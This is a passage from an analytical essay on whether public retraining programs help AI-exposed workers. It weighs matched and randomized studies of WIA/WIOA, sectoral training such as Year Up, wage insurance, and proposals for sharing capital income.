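*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied those vouchers by matching 108,215 periods of WIA or WIOA training between 2012 and 2023 with people who received only job-search help. The members of each pair left the program in the same year and had previously worked in the same broad occupation with similar AI exposure. The researchers also matched them on traits such as age, education and location.

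Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470, or 14%, more per quarter than their matches in the nine months after training. If training caused the whole difference, it would repay a $2,500 voucher within two quarters, before counting any wages lost during the course. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained less, about $1,040 a quarter. In a revision that extends to 2024, Hyman and colleagues put the return for exposed workers at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed work.

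These are large gains, and selection could explain some of them. Caseworkers decide who may train, which Hyman and colleagues say makes entry more like a random draw. But it could make entry less random if caseworkers favor the people they think will succeed. It is reassuring that the pairs had similar earnings before training, even though the researchers did not match them on earnings. However, occupation codes were available for only 22% of training periods. The main sample also includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, though adding the others barely changed the result.

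The study is also less about AI than its title suggests. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that its exposed workers had typically been customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. They include some of the remote service workers Jacobs worries about, but few of the graduates hoping for careers in law or consulting. AI had displaced few of them by 2023, so their success is not evidence about retraining people whose occupations AI has shrunk.

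### How much of the doubt survives

Jacobs uses matched results against TAA, so he cannot dismiss the favorable matched study without also discounting the unfavorable one. If only randomized evidence counts, the record is mainly temporary gains for JTPA's adults, no gains for its young people, and a WIA trial that barely tested training. This justifies his skepticism about large promises but does not show that retraining fails.

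Differences in the job market may explain why the WIA trial and the study of AI-exposed workers had different results. The trial began with national unemployment near 9%, and many of its local areas ran out of training money. Hyman and colleagues found the largest returns in recent years, when employers were short of workers. If training works best when workers are scarce, it would help least if AI reduced hiring across many occupations at once, which would strengthen Jacobs's case. However, Hyman and colleagues cite an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations, which suggested that such programs work better in weak labor markets.

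His study with Canedy supports his doubts better than the JTPA trial does. They analyzed about 23 million periods of WIOA participation, mostly by people who got job-search help without training. Where the records allowed a comparison, 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. They scored each outcome from −1 to 1, giving half the weight to changes in pay and half to whether the new job involved less routine work, because routine work was easier for earlier technology to automate. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. This is probably too favorable, because they could not score people who left the program without finding work.

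About 76% of people who received training earned more afterwards, though many had enrolled at a low point. About 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29% to jobs with less routine manual work, compared with about 22% of those who did not train. Jacobs and Canedy call the increase slight, which understates the 39% figure, but most trainees still did not leave routine work. They do not claim that training caused any of these changes.

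Routine work is also different from work exposed to AI. Jacobs and Canedy point out that someone who leaves a routine job may count as a success even if they move into an occupation that AI could affect more. Their results therefore apply mainly to past computerization. If AI displaced far more people, WIOA would have to move most of its participants into a different kind of work, which it has rarely done.

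## Why does he think retraining fails, and what would he do instead?

Jacobs gives three explanations for the weak results of public retraining: many people cannot or will not take part, providers struggle to teach the right skills, and there may be too few good jobs for trainees to move into. In the essay he admits that researchers can only speculate about the causes. He proposes better forecasts, new teaching methods, more trials and a broader idea of what training is for. These proposals would do little to create good jobs or to counter the shift of income to capital that he begins with.

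### Three explanations of failure

Training takes time and money that poor people often lack. Participants may have to pay for travel and childcare, and many are single parents. People who still have a job but expect to lose it would also give up wages, and Jacobs doubts that a training allowance would persuade families without savings to take that risk. Older workers may see little point in learning a new trade shortly before retirement. Those who want to train face a confusing choice, since WIOA funds about 7,000 providers and 75,000 programs in more than 700 occupational fields. The websites that describe them rarely give results that people can compare.

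The number of programs is documented, and nobody disputes that training costs people income. How many people stay away for these reasons is harder to estimate because WIOA's records leave out anyone who never enrolled, though they contain some hints. Jacobs and Canedy found that 84% of participants were already unemployed when they joined, so the system rarely reaches people before they lose their jobs. Among participants whose records allowed a score, 65% of those aged 20 to 24 improved on the combined measure of pay and routine work, compared with 47% of those aged 60 to 64. That fits Jacobs's point about older workers, but employers' reluctance to hire them could explain it equally well.

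Retraining providers vary widely in quality, and Jacobs says the evidence doesn't reliably show which ones are good. Providers also have to guess which skills employers will want in several years, and AI makes this harder. Jacobs says organizers often report trouble anticipating demand, but he has no estimate of how much their wrong guesses harm trainees. In the WIOA records, the local board in charge was one of the best predictors of success, after a person's previous occupation and industry. Good management could explain this, but so could a healthy local economy. Participants also improved more often in Alabama (67%) than in New York (46%), which Jacobs and Canedy attribute to lower starting wages rather than better programs.

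To support his point about jobs, Jacobs cites some historical evidence that past technologies temporarily reduced the number of skilled jobs and that workers displaced by robots ended up in lower-paid service work. He applies this to AI only as conjecture, writing that similar problems "could emerge" if graduates cannot find the careers they expected.

Better teaching would not solve a shortage of jobs. Suppose 100 former clerks compete for 40 well-paid openings. A good course changes which 40 are hired, but 60 still miss out even if all 100 finish it with top marks. Training does put more people into good work when employers cannot fill their vacancies. A hospital short of nurses, for example, can hire every clerk who qualifies as one. Jacobs's explanation is therefore weakest when some industries remain short of staff.

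### His four proposals

Jacobs first proposes that AI companies help governments forecast demand for labor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes broad forecasts by occupation. Jacobs wants more detailed ones that draw on tests of the latest AI models, records of what people ask chatbots to do, job advertisements, and surveys of employers and graduates. These forecasts would help training providers decide what to teach, but they would not pay for childcare or create vacancies. Neither tests of AI models nor AI exposure scores show what firms will automate. Job advertisements and employer surveys are probably better guides because they reflect what firms do or plan to do.

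He would also experiment with online and AI-assisted courses. Almost 80% of WIOA training is entirely in person and only 7% is entirely online, which excludes some people in remote areas. AI tutors could adapt the material to each learner, and some courses could teach people to use AI. Flexible hours might also help parents, although online courses don't replace lost wages. Jacobs acknowledges that online education has often disappointed, and he cites no trial in which an AI tutor helped displaced workers into better jobs. In their 2026 paper, Jacobs and Canedy suggest a more modest use of AI, to help participants with the confusing choice among thousands of programs.

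Third, he proposes randomized trials for workers displaced by technology, a group the large American trials did not study separately. Smaller experiments by companies and academics would use the same measures, so researchers could combine the results. Trials would help governments find good providers and stop paying bad ones, but they take years, and AI may change the job market in the meantime.

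An ordinary trial would also miss the problem of too few jobs. If 20 trainees take jobs that 20 people outside the trial would otherwise have got, researchers would count 20 successes. To detect this, they have to compare whole local labor markets that receive different amounts of the program, as the economist Bruno Crépon and colleagues did with job-search help in France.

Finally, Jacobs would give training goals beyond employment, such as improving community life. This is his only proposal that responds to a lasting shortage of jobs, but people without work need an income as well as a purpose. He comes closer to addressing income in the Brookings commentary, where he questions tying government benefits to employment. Jacobs and Canedy add that some people might gain more from direct income transfers than from any work program. None of these texts says who would qualify, how much they would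 receive or who would pay.

### Training designed with employers

Sectoral training has the best trial results of any kind of retraining. In 2022 J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, summarized four randomized evaluations of nine sectoral programs and reported large gains in employment and earnings. Year Up, one of the best-known programs, is a full-time, year-long course that prepares low-income young adults for jobs in information technology and finance. Its trial included 2,544 people aged 18 to 24 at eight urban sites, according to *Evidence Summary for Year Up’s Original Model* (2026), published by the foundation Arnold Ventures. The foundation also reports, in *A unique workforce development program shows promise in reducing inequality*, that each dollar spent on Year Up returned $1.66 within five years through higher tax revenue and savings on other social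 programs.

Ordinary job training does much less. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the AI company, combined 56 randomized American studies. The offer of a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. A few sectoral programs achieved gains several times larger, but attempts to copy them often failed, which supports Jacobs's doubt that the results would generalize. Year Up's participants were also young and had all finished high school or an equivalent, so its success is a poor guide to what would help a 50-year-old accountant.

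Jacobs's suspicion that sectoral programs only redistribute good jobs is also plausible. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* attributes the programs' success to teaching skills that many employers recognize, preparing people for well-paid industries, and lowering barriers to those industries, especially for women and people of color. Programs could do all of this without increasing the number of good jobs. They would still be worth running, because they would give poor people a fairer chance at those jobs, but they wouldn't make up for jobs lost to AI.

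By 2026 Jacobs was recommending employer-led training more firmly. He and Canedy urge governments to support apprenticeships and partnerships with private firms. They report that 71% of WIOA's apprentices improved on their measure, compared with 58% of people who received no training. But the average improvement was small, with apprentices scoring 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1 and people without training 0.04. Courses customized for a particular employer did somewhat better, at 0.08. Apprentices had the same average wage score as people without training and did not move into less routine work. Jacobs and Canedy also found possible benefits when they matched apprentices with similar participants, though selection could explain them.

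Will Raderman, a policy adviser at the Searchlight Institute, would not rely on any single kind of training. In the Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets*, he argues that apprenticeships are too expensive to use for every change of job, and that a short credential is sometimes enough. He wants Congress to fund a range of long and short courses and move money quickly toward those that work. Since nobody knows where AI will increase demand for labor, this seems wiser than committing most of the budget to health care, for example. Raderman also wants to merge funding streams and give workers detailed information about each option, so his plan need not conflict with Jacobs's complaint about 75,000 programs. The plan depends on better data, because most states' wage records do not include job titles or hours worked.

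### Wage insurance

Wage insurance helps people who take a worse-paid job after losing a better one. Trade Adjustment Assistance has offered it to workers aged 50 and over, who could choose it instead of training. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could receive up to $5,000 a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the effect. Workers who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 50 are similar, but only the older ones qualified. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50 and draws some people out of work, so the researchers measured the change at 50 among workers whose petitions for trade assistance the government had rejected, and subtracted it. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000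 firms.

Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years after a layoff. The effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, without counting the subsidy. Workers just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 over the same period, so the gain was about 26%. The gain came mostly from returning to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people moved to better employers or changed industry more often. They calculate that the program paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

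AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) gives the employment effect as "8% to 17%", which is usually a smaller increase than 8 to 17 percentage points. If half of a group would have found work anyway, an 8% increase brings the share to 54%, while an increase of 8 percentage points brings it to 58%. The article also lists Germany's Kurzarbeit as wage insurance, but that program subsidizes shorter hours for people who keep their jobs.

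Tests of wage insurance in Canada and Germany had weaker results, perhaps because of the programs' rules. The Canadian program required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and in the American study more than 40% of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than that. The German program required people to apply before starting their new job, and few took part.

Wage insurance avoids several of the problems that Jacobs sees in retraining. Workers do not have to give up months of pay to study, and officials do not have to predict which skills employers will want. But wage insurance does not create good jobs, and a much larger program might leave more people competing for the same openings. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that their cost calculation does not cover such effects. Wage insurance also does not help graduates who cannot find a first job, because they have no previous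 wage to insure.

In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found that wage insurance and TAA training in Virginia may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. The main advantage of wage insurance is getting people back to work faster. Jacobs and Canedy mention the national study's results but do not include wage insurance among their recommendations.

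### Sharing the income from capital

Retraining can raise someone's wages, but it does not give them a share of the profits that Jacobs expects AI to produce. He had called for redistribution in his 2023 talk in Poland, but in the retraining essay and the Brookings commentary he proposes no tax on capital and no plan for wider ownership of companies.

Jacobs joined a project on this subject. In April 2025, *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* (Cheng, 2025) introduced a series of essays on how societies should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most human mental work, and listed him as a contributor. Cheng calls for tax reform and mentions possible essays on the global minimum corporate tax and on a program like TAA for workers displaced by AI, but does not say who would write them.

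Jacobs does not appear to have published an essay on tax or ownership in the series. His contribution may just be the retraining essay, since the Windfall Trust republished it and Deric Cheng is the trust's research director, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How to Rebuild the Social Contract After AGI (with Deric Cheng)*. Either way, the series does not include the missing policy.

Anthropic (2026) goes further in its *Economic Policy Framework* of June 2026, tying its proposals to the US unemployment rate. At about 5%, it proposes giving Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, and funding wage insurance and sectoral training. At about 10%, it proposes longer unemployment benefits, a basic income for people who have exhausted them or cannot find a first job, and support for industry-wide rules to slow job losses. If unemployment passed its historical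 peaks, the options would include higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on AI use, a universal basic income and public wealth funds. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case, so its tax plan is also unfinished.

The investment accounts directly address the shift of income that Jacobs describes, because people who own shares receive part of the return to capital. They work slowly, as Anthropic concedes. At an assumed return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,630 in ten years. The unemployment rate is also an imperfect trigger, since it can stay low while firms stop hiring young people. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labor force participation and the labor share.

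AI Frontiers orders many of the same ideas by time. Wage insurance and larger unemployment benefits come first. Tax reform follows, because governments that rely on taxing wages will lose revenue if income moves to capital. In the long term, the public would own shares in AI companies, and governments would provide services such as health care and child care to everyone, whether or not they have a job. The article cites economists who want to start spreading ownership now, since it could take decades. It presents these stages as a likely sequence, whereas Jacobs presents mass displacement only as a possibility. Anthropic's approach is more cautious, because its triggers would delay the most expensive measures until unemployment rose.

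Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups policies by purpose. "Brakes", such as a 2025 Illinois law against using AI in place of mental health professionals, slow automation. "Buffers", such as unemployment insurance and retraining, reduce the harm to people who lose work. "Shifts", such as a shorter working week or public wealth funds, change the role of work more deeply.

The remaining group, "steers", comes closest to addressing Jacobs's worry about too few good jobs. Brookings agrees that training alone does not create good jobs, and suggests changing what employers want instead. Governments could stop taxing labor more heavily than investment in software, and could buy from firms that use AI to make workers more productive. They could also recruit and train people for nursing and the building trades, where employers are already short of staff. Brookings does not estimate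 how many jobs these measures would create or what they would cost.
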